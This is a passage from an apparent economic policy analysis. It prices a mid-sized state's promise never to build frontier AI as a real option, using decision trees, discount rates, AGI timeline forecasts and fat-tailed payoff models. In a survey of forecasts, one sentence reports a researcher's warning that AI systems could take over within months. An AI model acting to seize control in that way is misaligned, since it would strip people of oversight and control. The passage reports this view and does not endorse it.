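Given the chances in the example, an attempt is worth $201 billion before costs to a leader with M's stakes, $80 billion to M and $8 billion to a distant state of the same size. The distant state's promise would cost less than M's, but it lowers the chance that another frontier developer appears by only two percentage points, compared with twenty for M's, so both cost about $4 billion per point. The buyer gets even less if the distant state would probably never make an attempt.

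States far from the frontier can have a better chance of reaching it through a joint project. Suppose ten such states, each with a 0.02 chance alone, could have a 0.2 chance together. Paying one of them to stay out achieves little if the other nine can continue without it. But if that state has the group's only spare electricity, its promise to stay out could stop the project.

A host can matter in the same way even if it has no researchers. If a developer's home government renounced frontier AI, the developer could move to a country with cheap power that had not renounced it. A renunciation that covers every firm on the host's territory would prevent that move, so the buyer might pay far more for it than the host's own 2% chance of reaching the frontier would suggest.

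## Pricing the renunciation as an option

An attempt to reach the frontier would be worth about $80 billion to M on average, before costs. But M can wait to learn more before deciding whether to spend the money, so its price for renouncing should be the value of that option.

### Sunk costs and the freedom to wait

The theory of real options began in corporate finance. Myers (1976), in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, divided a firm's value into the assets it already has and its opportunities to invest later. Each opportunity resembles a call option, which is the right to buy a share at a fixed "exercise price". For the firm, the exercise price is the cost of the investment, and the firm will pay it only if the asset it gets is worth more. Myers also considered a firm that sets the money aside and promises to invest in every case. That firm would have to accept projects that lose money,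 and its value would fall by the average size of those losses.

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, explains the value of waiting with the example of a widget factory. The factory costs $800 and produces one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 this year. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, a firm that builds today gets sales worth $1,100 on average, for a net gain of $300. A firm that waits a year builds only if the price has gone up, in which case it gains $850. A one-in-two chance of that gain next year is worth $386 today. The firm gives up a year of sales by waiting, but it avoids the risk of paying $800 for a factory that turns out to be worth $550.

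Suppose a competitor asks the firm to promise never to build. An offer of $300 would be too low, because the firm would give up an opportunity worth $386. Likewise, the expected profit of a programme started today understates what a state gives up when it renounces frontier AI.

The extra $86 exists because the firm can't get its $800 back, doesn't yet know the price and is free to wait. If it could always resell the factory for $800, it would build today and sell if the price fell. If it had to build now or never, the opportunity would be worth only $300. Spending on an AI programme is also a sunk cost, since chips go out of date within a few years and a failed attempt leaves little else to sell. M's freedom to wait is less secure than the firm's, because rivals may move first, which reduces the value of waiting. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) shows this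 effect in a race to AGI.

Waiting can be right even when an investment already looks profitable. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) found in simulations with reasonable inputs that it was best to wait until the benefits were twice the cost. If an attempt costs M $50 billion, the average benefit of $80 billion is only 1.6 times the cost.

### Why uncertainty raises the price

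Suppose the widget price could move to $180 or $20 instead of $150 or $50. Building today still earns $300 on average, but the right to wait is now worth $536, because the high price is higher and the firm can avoid building if the price falls, however far it falls.

Pindyck uses this effect to explain what oil companies did in the mid-1980s. Oil prices fell while uncertainty about future prices rose. The companies paid more than ever for offshore leases but spent less on developing them. Greater uncertainty had made the right to drill more valuable and drilling itself less attractive. In the same way, uncertainty about AI may explain why M has no frontier programme and may make its right to start one more valuable.

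Uncertainty adds to the value of waiting only if it is resolved before the holder pays. M can find out whether AI has become a cheap commodity before it spends anything, but it will learn whether its own attempt works only after spending the money. Doubt about success therefore adds nothing to the value of waiting.

### Why the Black–Scholes formula does not carry over

Traders use the Black–Scholes formula to price stock options, and an analyst might hope to use it here. It values the right to pay K at a later date T for an asset worth X today:

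option value = X × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂).

Here r is the risk-free interest rate, and N(d₁) and N(d₂) are weights between 0 and 1 that depend partly on how much the asset's value fluctuates.

The formula works because a trader can cancel the option's risk by trading the asset itself. In Pindyck's widget example, someone who holds the right to build the factory and has borrowed and sold 8.5 widgets will owe a net $425 next year whether the price rises or falls. A position without risk must earn the riskless interest rate, so the option must be worth $386, regardless of anyone's attitude to risk.

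No traded asset tracks the value of national AI capability in this way. Shares in an American developer are a poor substitute because they follow that company's profits, not what M's whole economy would gain from having a developer at home. If Washington banned exports of the best models, those shares might fall just as a developer in M became most valuable. The formula also assumes that values change in small random steps, whereas the value of a developer to M could jump from $20 billion to $3 trillion.

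When there is no matching asset, Pindyck suggests comparing the possible strategies directly, using probabilities and a discount rate that the analyst chooses. He warns that theory then offers no way to find the correct rate. According to *Model Risk in Real Option Valuation* (2018), the result also depends on the decision-maker's views of the future and attitude to risk. Two governments with the same opportunity could therefore reasonably put different prices on it.

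The formula can badly overstate an option's value when a cost is discounted twice, as happened in a study of nuclear fusion. Bednyagin and Gnansounou (2018), in *Real Options Valuation of Fusion Energy R&D Programme*, estimated that fusion plants would bring in €324 billion and cost €203 billion to build and run, both in present values. That leaves €121 billion, or €85 billion after research costs. Black–Scholes gave €245 billion before research costs, about twice as much. Most of the increase arises because the formula discounts K, the cost of the plants, over the 42 years until they open. This shrinks the €203 billion to €79 billion, although it was already a present value. With the cost discounted only once, the formula gives about €130 billion.

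A simple check for such mistakes is that the option should be worth more than a firm commitment by exactly the losses its holder avoids by declining. Bednyagin and Gnansounou also found that volatility made almost no difference to their result, which is a warning sign in a method meant to value flexibility under uncertainty.

A decision tree is easier to check, because it lists every outcome with its probability. Angelis, Ford and Dillard (2013), in *Real Options in Military System Acquisition*, used one for the Javelin anti-tank missile. In 1986 the US Army didn't know which of three guidance technologies would work, so it paid a separate team $30 million to develop and demonstrate each one. The $90 million bought the right to choose the most successful system later. Angelis and colleagues concluded that the three options were worth more than the Army paid, though it could have saved more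 by paying the teams different amounts.

Few people have applied real options to state technology or weapons programmes. Bednyagin and Gnansounou describe several studies of renewable-energy research, including a valuation of the American federal programme. Kim, Giachetti and Park (2018) discuss using the method to buy weapons that can adapt to uncertain threats. Volpe observes in *Proliferation Persuasion* (2015) that states able to make material for nuclear weapons usually delay or forgo the "nuclear weapons option", but he does not price that option. The fusion and missile studies value programmes that governments wanted to pursue. Pricing a promise never to start one is a new and untested use of the method.

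### M's decision tree

In three years, M learns which of the three cases it is in. It may then pay an exercise cost of $50 billion for an attempt that has a 0.2 chance of success. This cost covers only the attempt, because the values for owning a developer are already net of its running costs. All amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

| Case | Chance | Value if the attempt succeeds | Average value of an attempt | After the $50 billion cost | M's choice | Chance × gain |
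|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is a cheap commodity | 0.6 | 20 | 4 | −46 | Decline | 0 |
| The premium is large | 0.3 | 300 | 60 | 10 | Attempt | 3 |
| AI transforms the economy | 0.1 | 3,000 | 600 | 550 | Attempt | 55 |

The last column adds up to $58 billion. Discounted at 5% a year for three years, that is 58 / 1.05³, or about $50 billion today. This is M's base price, equal to 2.5% of one year's GDP. It happens to match the cost of an attempt, but the two figures measure different things.

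For other states or other assumptions, the same calculation is

price = sum over cases of [p × max(s × V − C, 0)] / (1 + r)^t,

where p is the chance of each case, s the chance of success, V the value of success, C the exercise cost, r the discount rate and t the years until the decision. The "max" stands for the freedom to decline, since M takes zero whenever an attempt would lose money on average.

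If M had to commit in advance to making the attempt in year three, it would also pay the $50 billion in the commodity case. Its expected profit would be 0.2 × $402 billion − $50 billion, or $30.4 billion, which is about $26 billion today. The option is worth $27.6 billion more in year-three money because M can decline, avoiding a 0.6 chance of losing $46 billion.

M could also start today, but even if it got all the same benefits three years sooner, it would expect only $30.4 billion, compared with $50 billion from waiting. *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment* (Dixit, Pindyck and Sødal, 1997) describes this kind of decision as a trade-off between the size of the net benefit and how soon it arrives. For M, avoiding a wasted programme outweighs the three-year delay.

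The tree also shows that greater uncertainty makes the option more valuable. Suppose success is worth $100 billion in the large-premium case and $3,600 billion in the transformation case. The average is still $402 billion, so a firm commitment is worth the same as before. But M would now decline in the large-premium case as well, and the value of its option would rise from $58 billion to $67 billion.

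The transformation case supplies $55 billion of the $58 billion, or 95%. It made up three-quarters of the average value before costs, but its share rises because the exercise cost eliminates all the value of the commodity case and most of the value of the large-premium case. If M were certain that AI would never transform its economy, it could sell its renunciation for under $3 billion. An analyst should therefore spend most of their effort estimating three numbers: the chance of a transformation, what a developer would then be worth, and M's chance of building one in that world.

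A distant state with stakes as large as M's but a 0.02 chance of success would lose $42 billion on average if it committed to an attempt. It still gives up something by signing, because it could otherwise decline in the first two cases and try only if AI transformed the economy, when an attempt would earn $10 billion on average. A one-in-ten chance of that is worth about $0.9 billion today, which an estimate based only on the expected profit from committing would put at zero.

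### Testing the estimate

The probabilities in the tree are invented, and no past record can confirm them. Analysts usually respond by changing each input to see how far the price moves. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, reviewed 131 papers and found that 66% changed one input at a time. Only four used methods that vary all the inputs together and measure how much each one matters. Changing one input at a time doesn't show how the inputs combine. Doubling the chance of a transformation adds $55 billion to M's $58 billion option value, and halving the chance of success instead subtracts $33 billion. Adding both effects to the original value gives $80 billion, but making both changes in the tree gives $50 billion.

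The next table varies both inputs and gives M's price today in billions of dollars. The chance of the commodity case is adjusted so that the probabilities still total 100%.

| Chance of success | Transformation 0.05 | Transformation 0.1 | Transformation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 22 | 43 |
| 0.2 | 26 | 50 | 98 |
| 0.3 | 47 | 84 | 157 |

The table still gives M the same chance of success in every case. With the more realistic chances suggested earlier (0.25 in the commodity case, 0.15 with a large premium and 0.05 in a transformation), only the transformation case justifies an attempt. M's price then falls from $50 billion to about $9 billion. An analyst with time to refine only one number should refine M's chance of success in the transformation case.

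The exercise cost may be too low as well, since $50 billion is only about what OpenAI has committed to spend on computing for a single year. Doubling it to $100 billion lowers M's price only to $43 billion, because an attempt in the transformation case would still be very profitable. At $500 billion, Leicht's figure for a joint project of allied democracies, the price is about $9 billion.

Adner and Levinthal (2004) raise a different objection in *What Is Not a Real Option*. The owner of a stock option can look up the share price any day but can't change it. An organisation developing a technology has no such signal, and much of what it learns depends on what it does. M might wait three years and still not know which case it is in. If M had only a 50% chance of recognising a transformation in time, the option would be worth $26 billion today, no more than a blind commitment.

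Adner and Levinthal also doubt that organisations can stop when they should. The people running a project rarely agree with the executives above them about when to end it, and because nobody can prove that a technology will never work, they can always argue for another year. A national AI programme would face the same problem, because ministers, universities and contractors would all have reasons to continue. Suppose M has a one-in-two chance of going ahead in the commodity case for political reasons. The value of its option today then falls to $38 billion, because a government that can't refuse a bad programme has less to lose by renouncing. A finance ministry may therefore put a lower price on the same promise than the ministry that hopes to run the programme.

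Real options rarely have a clear expiry date. Adner and Levinthal point out that this invites overvaluation, because a longer life makes an option look more valuable. M's right to build would never legally expire, but it could become useless. Tran (2026) notes in *Who Can Change Course?* that export controls or supply disruptions can remove a state's options with little warning. M's 0.2 chance of success already accounts for a 50% chance of being unable to get enough chips, so the analyst shouldn't deduct for that risk again.

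The tree may also undervalue M's option because it gives M only one date to decide. A lasting promise also gives up later chances. Suppose AI looks like a cheap commodity in year three, but has a 5% chance of transforming the economy by year six, when M could make an attempt on the same terms. That second chance would add about $12 billion to today's price.

Christoph (2026), in *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy*, accepts that some national AI spending is best understood as buying an option. He recommends small, staged bets, each with a date for renewal or closure. Those dates would make projects easier to stop, and M can also learn things from a small project that it can't learn by waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) makes a similar argument about companies adopting AI. Waiting preserves flexibility but builds no internal capability, while a pilot builds some without a full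 commitment. If M could learn for certain from a pilot whether a full attempt would succeed, it would never pay $50 billion for a failure, and the value of its option would rise from $58 billion to $74 billion in year-three money. A real pilot would leave some uncertainty, so it would raise the value by less.

An option also loses value if skills decay during the wait. Myers stressed that a business keeps its value only through continual effort, including recruiting and training. Suppose M's chance of success would fall to 0.1 if its best engineers left during the three years, and that research posts and computers costing $2 billion a year would keep them. M's option is worth about $22 billion today without that spending and about $45 billion with it, which is $50 billion minus about $5 billion of upkeep. M should pay for the upkeep while it waits, and ask $45 billion to renounce rather than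 $50 billion, because signing would save it the expense. Any skills it kept after signing would lower the price further.

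## How timelines and discount rates change the price

M's base price is $50 billion if M learns in three years what AI has become and discounts later gains at 5% a year. Both assumptions are open to dispute. Some prominent forecasters moved their dates for advanced AI earlier by more than a year between August and November 2026.

### Earlier dates raise a leader's price and can lower M's

If the payoff comes earlier, discounting removes less of its value, but a state that is behind has less time to catch up. For a state already in the lead, only the discounting matters.

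A leader with M's stakes and a 0.5 chance of success would make an attempt if the premium were large or if AI transformed the economy, and its option would be worth $175 billion when it had to decide. M's chance of success depends more on the date. Suppose it is 0.05 if the decision comes in three years but 0.2 if it comes in ten, because M could use the extra time to build power stations, train engineers and find chips. Amounts are in billions of dollars, discounted at 5%.

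| State | Years until decision | Chance of success | Option value at decision | Price today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 3 | 0.5 | 175 | 151 |
| Leader | 10 | 0.5 | 175 | 107 |
| M | 3 | 0.05 | 10 | 8.6 |
| M | 10 | 0.2 | 58 | 35.6 |

If M's chance were 0.2 at either date, moving the decision from ten years away to three would raise its price from $35.6 billion to $50 billion. But M would have less time to catch up, and the resulting drop in its chance cuts the price to $8.6 billion. The earlier date would raise M's price overall only if M's chance in three years were above about 0.15. The argument that AGI is imminent, and that a state's right to build it is therefore very valuable, works for the United States but probably not for M.

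M's chance also depends on how fast AI improves once it can do its own research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claim that progress will then accelerate until it produces superintelligence. He has become much more confident of the first and only moderately more confident of the second. If automation comes early but progress stays steady, M may still be able to catch up afterwards, whereas sharp acceleration could make even a lead of a few months impossible to close.

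### Choosing the discount rate

Economists often derive a discount rate from the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + η × g.

Here ρ is impatience, g is the yearly growth of consumption, and η is aversion to inequality, in this case between a poorer present and a richer future. The higher η is, the faster an extra dollar loses value as people get richer.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses an impatience of 1% and an η of 1 as a benchmark. The discount rate is then 2% if the economy grows 1% a year, and 31% if it grows 30% a year, the paper's threshold for transformative AI. M's $58 billion option, ten years away, is worth about $48 billion today at 2% and $4 billion at 31%.

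An analyst who uses a 31% discount rate in M's decision tree must also change the payoffs, because a developer would probably be worth more in an economy growing that fast. If its value stays at a fixed share of M's output, the payoff grows as fast as the economy. With an η of 1, that growth cancels the growth term in the discount rate, leaving only the 1% for impatience. With an η of 2, the rate is 61%, and each year of delay cuts the present value by about a fifth even though the payoff is growing. The worked example keeps M's economy at its present size and the rate at 5%, which is simpler but doesn't show how sensitive the result is to η.

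The risk of extinction raises the discount rate, because nobody would be left to collect the payoff. If M believed that AI had a 2% chance each year of causing extinction, its discount rate would rise from 5% to about 7%, and its price with a ten-year date would fall from $35.6 billion to $29.5 billion. Uncertainty about growth lowers the rate, because people save more when they might end up poor.

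### What interest rates reveal about expected AI

People have less reason to save if they expect to become much richer or die soon. Real interest rates should therefore rise if investors expect transformative AI, whether they think it will go well or badly. In the post that grew into their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low. Either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely within that time, or the market was badly wrong. The paper supports the link with inflation-linked bonds and forecasts from 89 countries, in which higher expected growth goes with higher real rates.

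Newer evidence makes low rates harder to interpret. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US government bonds around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around releases that led users of the forecasting site Metaculus to expect AGI sooner. In a simple model, such a fall means investors expect slower growth or think an extreme outcome is less likely, which is a strange response to faster AI progress.

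Several other explanations fit the same data. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that in such a model AI enriches the owners of risky assets, while the households that set the price of safe bonds expect to consume less. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates* notes that worry about jobs can also offset the effect of expected riches. AI growth could also improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that their data can't settle the matter, so M shouldn't treat low interest rates as good evidence that AGI is far off.

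In Maresca's model, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares grows from 6% to over 20%. If M's payoff from a developer would rise and fall with the wider AI economy, M should discount it at roughly the return on shares. At 20%, the base price is $34 billion instead of $50 billion. A guaranteed yearly payment carries much less risk, so M should discount it at a far lower rate and may need a smaller payment than a single-rate calculation suggests.

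### Governments with short horizons

A government may discount the future more heavily than the country it runs. Suppose M's ministers have a one-in-five chance each year of losing office, and care only about gains that arrive while they are still in office. Their chance of lasting ten years is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. They would therefore accept about $4 billion, paid immediately, for a right worth $35.6 billion to M.

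The ministers' impatience lowers the payment they will accept but doesn't change what M gives up, so an analyst should report the $35.6 billion as M's price and treat the $4 billion as a warning that M might sell too cheaply. Yearly instalments reduce this danger because no single government can spend the whole sum, and they give later governments a reason to keep the promise. The payer's ministers also have short horizons and would prefer to leave the bill to their successors. A modest signing payment with large instalments after both countries' next elections might therefore suit both signing governments, but it would leave the deal to later governments that had not agreed to it.

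### Restraint when AGI could arrive in any year

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, extends a one-round game between two equal countries to many rounds. In each round, each country chooses either a baseline pace or a faster one that gives less attention to safety. With probability p, AGI does not arrive in that round and the game continues.

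When AGI arrives, the country that built it gets A and the other gets B. If either was accelerating, both also lose c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x of being first, where x is less than one half. Until AGI arrives, the countries earn smaller returns from ordinary AI. Each gets C if both keep to the baseline, and a country that accelerates alone gets F.

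If each country must choose one pace and keep it until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

The large bracket is the average gain to a country, when AGI arrives, from having accelerated alone. C − F is what the country loses by accelerating in each round before then. As AGI gets nearer, the gain at its arrival counts for more and the returns from earlier rounds count for less.

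For example, let A be 100, B 40, x 0.3 and c 4, so the bracket equals 0.2 × 60 − 4, or 8. Let C − F be 1. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the left side is 0.9 and restraint holds. If the chance is 20%, the left side is 2 and each country does better by accelerating. A yearly payment for keeping to the baseline would add to C. To restore restraint, the payment would have to exceed 1 at a yearly chance of 20%, and 7 at 50%.

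A nearer date has the opposite effect if accelerating is dangerous enough. Suppose c is 15, which makes the bracket −3, and accelerating yields 0.5 more per round until AGI arrives. Restraint is then unstable while the yearly chance of AGI is low, but becomes stable once that chance passes about 14%, because the danger is close enough to outweigh the interim gains.

Countries can also punish cheating. In one version of the game, both start at the baseline, and if either accelerates, both accelerate from then on. Abraham and colleagues show that when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, this threat sustains restraint as long as mutual restraint is worth more than mutual acceleration in the rounds before AGI arrives. If it is worth 2 more per round in the first example, restraint survives a 20% yearly chance of AGI but breaks down at 50%, because too few rounds are likely to remain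 in which to punish cheating.

The model keeps p constant and assumes that both countries agree on it. It also assumes that the countries are equally advanced, so either could be first without having to catch up. M would have to catch up, so it might gain almost nothing by accelerating shortly before AGI arrives. The growing temptation to accelerate in the model is therefore mainly a problem for agreements between leaders.

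### How far the forecasts disagree

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours, and if the trend continued, they would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, in the second half of 2028. The models were weaker at tasks that need judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

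A separate METR study had already led the AI Futures Project to bring its dates forward. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, largely because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that in 2027 a leading company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August, the most bullish of them gave this only a 50% chance before 2029. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

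Naam (2026) disagrees with forecasts of this kind in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares time-horizon estimates based on METR's measurements with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At METR's rate of doubling, a 33-fold gap amounts to about 18 months of progress, though Naam finds that the gap is widening. However, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred. Only company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly.

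*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other views, ranging from outright scepticism to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's warning that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. At a 5% discount rate, an 18-month delay would lower a leader's price by only about 7%, but it could raise M's price by far more if M used the time to catch up. M's analyst should therefore estimate a chance of success for each plausible date before trying to settle which date is right.

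### When the two sides expect different dates

Suppose the payer would give $3 billion today for each percentage point by which M's promise lowers the chance of another frontier developer. If the payer expects AGI in three years, it puts M's chance of becoming one at 5% and will pay up to $15 billion. If it expects AGI in ten years, it puts that chance at 20% and will pay up to $60 billion. M's minimum price depends on when M itself expects AGI.

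| M expects AGI in | Payer expects AGI in | M's minimum ($ billion) | Payer's maximum ($ billion) | Deal with a single payment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3 years | 8.6 | 15 | Yes |
| 10 years | 10 years | 35.6 | 60 | Yes |
| 3 years | 10 years | 8.6 | 60 | Yes, easily |
| 10 years | 3 years | 35.6 | 15 | No |

If M expects AGI later than the payer does, yearly payments that stop when AGI arrives can still make a deal possible. At $5 billion a year, M expects ten payments, with a present value of $38.6 billion. The payer expects to make three, at a present cost of $13.6 billion, so both accept.

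Neither side regrets the deal if it misjudges when AGI will arrive. If AGI arrives in three years, M has received $13.6 billion for an option worth $8.6 billion. If it arrives in ten, the payer has spent $38.6 billion on a promise worth $60 billion to it. But the payer saves money by announcing AGI early, and may be the one building it. The payments also stop just as M's losses from having no developer could become enormous.

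### Tying payments to observed progress

The payer could instead promise an amount that depends on what AI becomes. In place of $50 billion today, M might receive nothing in year three if AI is a cheap commodity, $10 billion if the premium is large, and $550 billion if AI transforms the economy. Each amount is what M's option would be worth in that case, given a 0.2 chance of success. The two sides would no longer have to agree on the probability of a transformation, one of the hardest numbers to estimate. They would still have to agree on M's chance of success, and M would need to believe that the payer could and would pay $550 billion.

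The contract would also need a test for which case has occurred. Time horizon is an obvious candidate, but its exact level is unreliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time moved by less than 10%. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 would make a payment a little over four months early or late. The parties could reduce disputes over timing by measuring growth in the time horizon since the signing, with the same method throughout.

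Paying a fixed sum for each doubling of the time horizon would create another problem, because doublings are not equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, shows that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. There is also no agreed time horizon at which to make a final payment. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubt that any finite time horizon corresponds to AI that could replace a company's programmers.

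Developers' own data might be more informative, but M may not be able to see it. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A payment formula that used such data would need an inspector whom both sides trust and whose findings the developer cannot withhold.

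Any measure of capability alone would also miss the gap between open models and the best closed ones, which partly determines M's loss. If open models keep pace, M gives up little however fast AI improves. The contract could therefore pay M a small yearly sum while the gap is under six months, and much more if it passes a year or a supplier cuts M off. The payer could lower its bill by releasing better open models, but M would then have better AI to use.

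## Whether finite compensation can match a possibly vast payoff

A contract that pays M $550 billion if AI transforms the economy assumes that success would then be worth $3,000 billion. The true figure might be a hundred times higher, and a critic could say that no figure is high enough. The critic's argument has three premises:

1. The payoff from AGI has no known upper limit.
2. When a payoff has no limit, small chances of enormous amounts can dominate its average, and may make the average infinite.
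3. A state should never sell an opportunity for less than its average payoff.

If all three hold and the average is infinite, no fixed sum is enough.

### How the tail sets the average

A distribution has a fat tail, in the sense used here, if extreme outcomes are likely enough to dominate the average. The standard example is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest possible payoff is 1, the chance of a payoff above x is

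P(X > x) = 1 / x^a.

The number a is called the tail index, and a lower index means a fatter tail. The mean is a / (a − 1) when a is above 1, so it is 2 for an index of 2, 3 for 1.5 and 11 for 1.1. At an index of 1, payoffs ten times as large are a tenth as likely, so each tenfold range adds as much to the mean as the one before it. The mean is therefore infinite, as it is for any lower index.

The $3,000 billion in M's decision tree could be such an average. A Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1,000 billion and an index of 1.5 has that mean, and gives M's base price of $50 billion. With an index of 2 the price is $33 billion, and with an index of 1.1 it is $188 billion. If the index is 1 or below, M has no finite price.

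Ordinary outcomes are little help in choosing between these indices. The median payoff is about $1,590 billion with an index of 1.5 and $1,880 billion with an index of 1.1, but the mean is nearly four times as large with an index of 1.1. Only the rare, enormous payoffs clearly distinguish the two indices, and nobody has observed one.

### Physical and economic limits

Physics sets an upper limit, though a remote one. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, compare energy demand with the sunlight that reaches Earth, which carries about 8,600 times the energy people now use. They think AI could raise the growth of electricity demand from 3% a year to 15%. Their formula implies that if all energy demand grew at 15% a year, it would equal that sunlight in about 60 years and the Sun's entire output about 140 years later.

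Progress in AI may level off much earlier. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies models in which AI improves itself and capability reaches infinity at a finite date. He expects something to stop the real process before then, such as the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or training data. He also shows that capability can reach infinity in finite time only if the time for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero. That seems unlikely to him, because designing better training methods takes months and designing new chip-making machines can take decades.

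An infinite score on a measure of capability would not necessarily mean an infinite payoff. Ord gives the example of the average time a system runs before it makes a mistake, which becomes infinite when the system reaches 100% reliability. The same is roughly true of METR's time horizon, so a contract that paid in proportion to it could require an unlimited payment for a limited gain.

Work that AI cannot do also limits the economic payoff. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks "weak links". For a simple illustration, suppose that output is

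output = 1 / (automated share / AI productivity + human share / human productivity),

and that both productivities start at 1. If AI becomes infinitely productive at half of all tasks, and people do as much of the other work as before, output only doubles. At 90% of tasks it rises tenfold, and at 99% a hundredfold. The vast payoff arrives only when AI takes over the last few tasks.

Jones and Tonetti simulate this process with American data. If automation continues as it has since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060. Even that date is well after the ten years M's values cover. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from a related essay in which Jones accepts that AI capabilities will keep growing very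 rapidly.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) projects much faster growth. Investment buys computing power, computing power automates tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. The model includes weak links, limits on the efficiency of chips and software, and the cost of expanding quickly. Even with these constraints, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. When the model also includes investor uncertainty, underinvestment in research and workers who can't change jobs, growth is still 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks.

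These results are a poor guide to timing. In the default run, the world economy grows 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The run also puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about half of what the world's workers earn in a year. Epoch AI does not present the model's output as a forecast.

Critics of GATE disagree about whether its estimates are too high or too low. Some say it leaves out the slow spread of new technology and the need for robots, while others say it omits AI that rapidly improves its own software. In a review, the economist Ben Golub objects that it fixes how far people and AI depend on each other's work, although that relationship will probably change as AI improves. GATE also omits AI's effect on research in other fields. According to its documentation, including this effect could make future consumption unbounded unless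 the model also limited energy, heat and raw materials. So GATE can't show that the payoff is finite, because its designers partly assumed that it is.

The analyst can still ask how much a limit on the payoff would matter. Suppose M's output would grow 30% a year for ten years with its own developer and not at all without one. The extra output would total about $91 trillion, thirty times the payoff in the tree. This case is extreme because M would also benefit from other countries' AI. If M's output instead rose 8,600-fold, in step with energy use, and stayed there for ten years, the limit would be about $170,000 trillion. The next table shows M's price today in billions of dollars, counting any payoff above the limit as equal to the limit.

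| Tail index | Limit of $91 trillion | Limit of $170,000 trillion | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 46 | 50 | 50 |
| 1.1 | 78 | 137 | 188 |
| 1 | 93 | 224 | No finite price |
| 0.5 | 311 | 14,200 | No finite price |

The choice between two defensible limits changes the price 46-fold when the index is 0.5, but the limit hardly affects the price when the index is 1.5. An analyst who adds a limit to get a finite price should therefore report how much of that price comes from the choice of limit.

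### The dismal theorem and Nordhaus's reply

Climate economists have argued about this problem. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, considered a society that doesn't know how widely its future income could vary. Because its past observations are limited, it can't rule out a much wider spread than it has seen, so its forecast has a fat tail even if the underlying process follows a bell curve. As the possible disaster gets larger, its probability falls fairly slowly, while the value of an extra dollar to the impoverished survivors rises exponentially.

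Weitzman's "dismal theorem" states that the amount society should sacrifice today for one more unit of future consumption rises without limit as the value placed on the survival of civilisation does. He kept the amount finite by capping that value, but warned that an arbitrary cap doesn't solve the problem, because it replaces infinity with a large number that depends on the cap.

Weitzman's theorem is about losses, so it doesn't show that a gain such as an AI windfall can be worth an infinite sum. It relies on each extra dollar becoming ever more valuable as people get poorer, whereas a windfall makes people richer and each extra dollar less valuable to them. His reasoning does support the claim that limited evidence can't rule out a fat tail.

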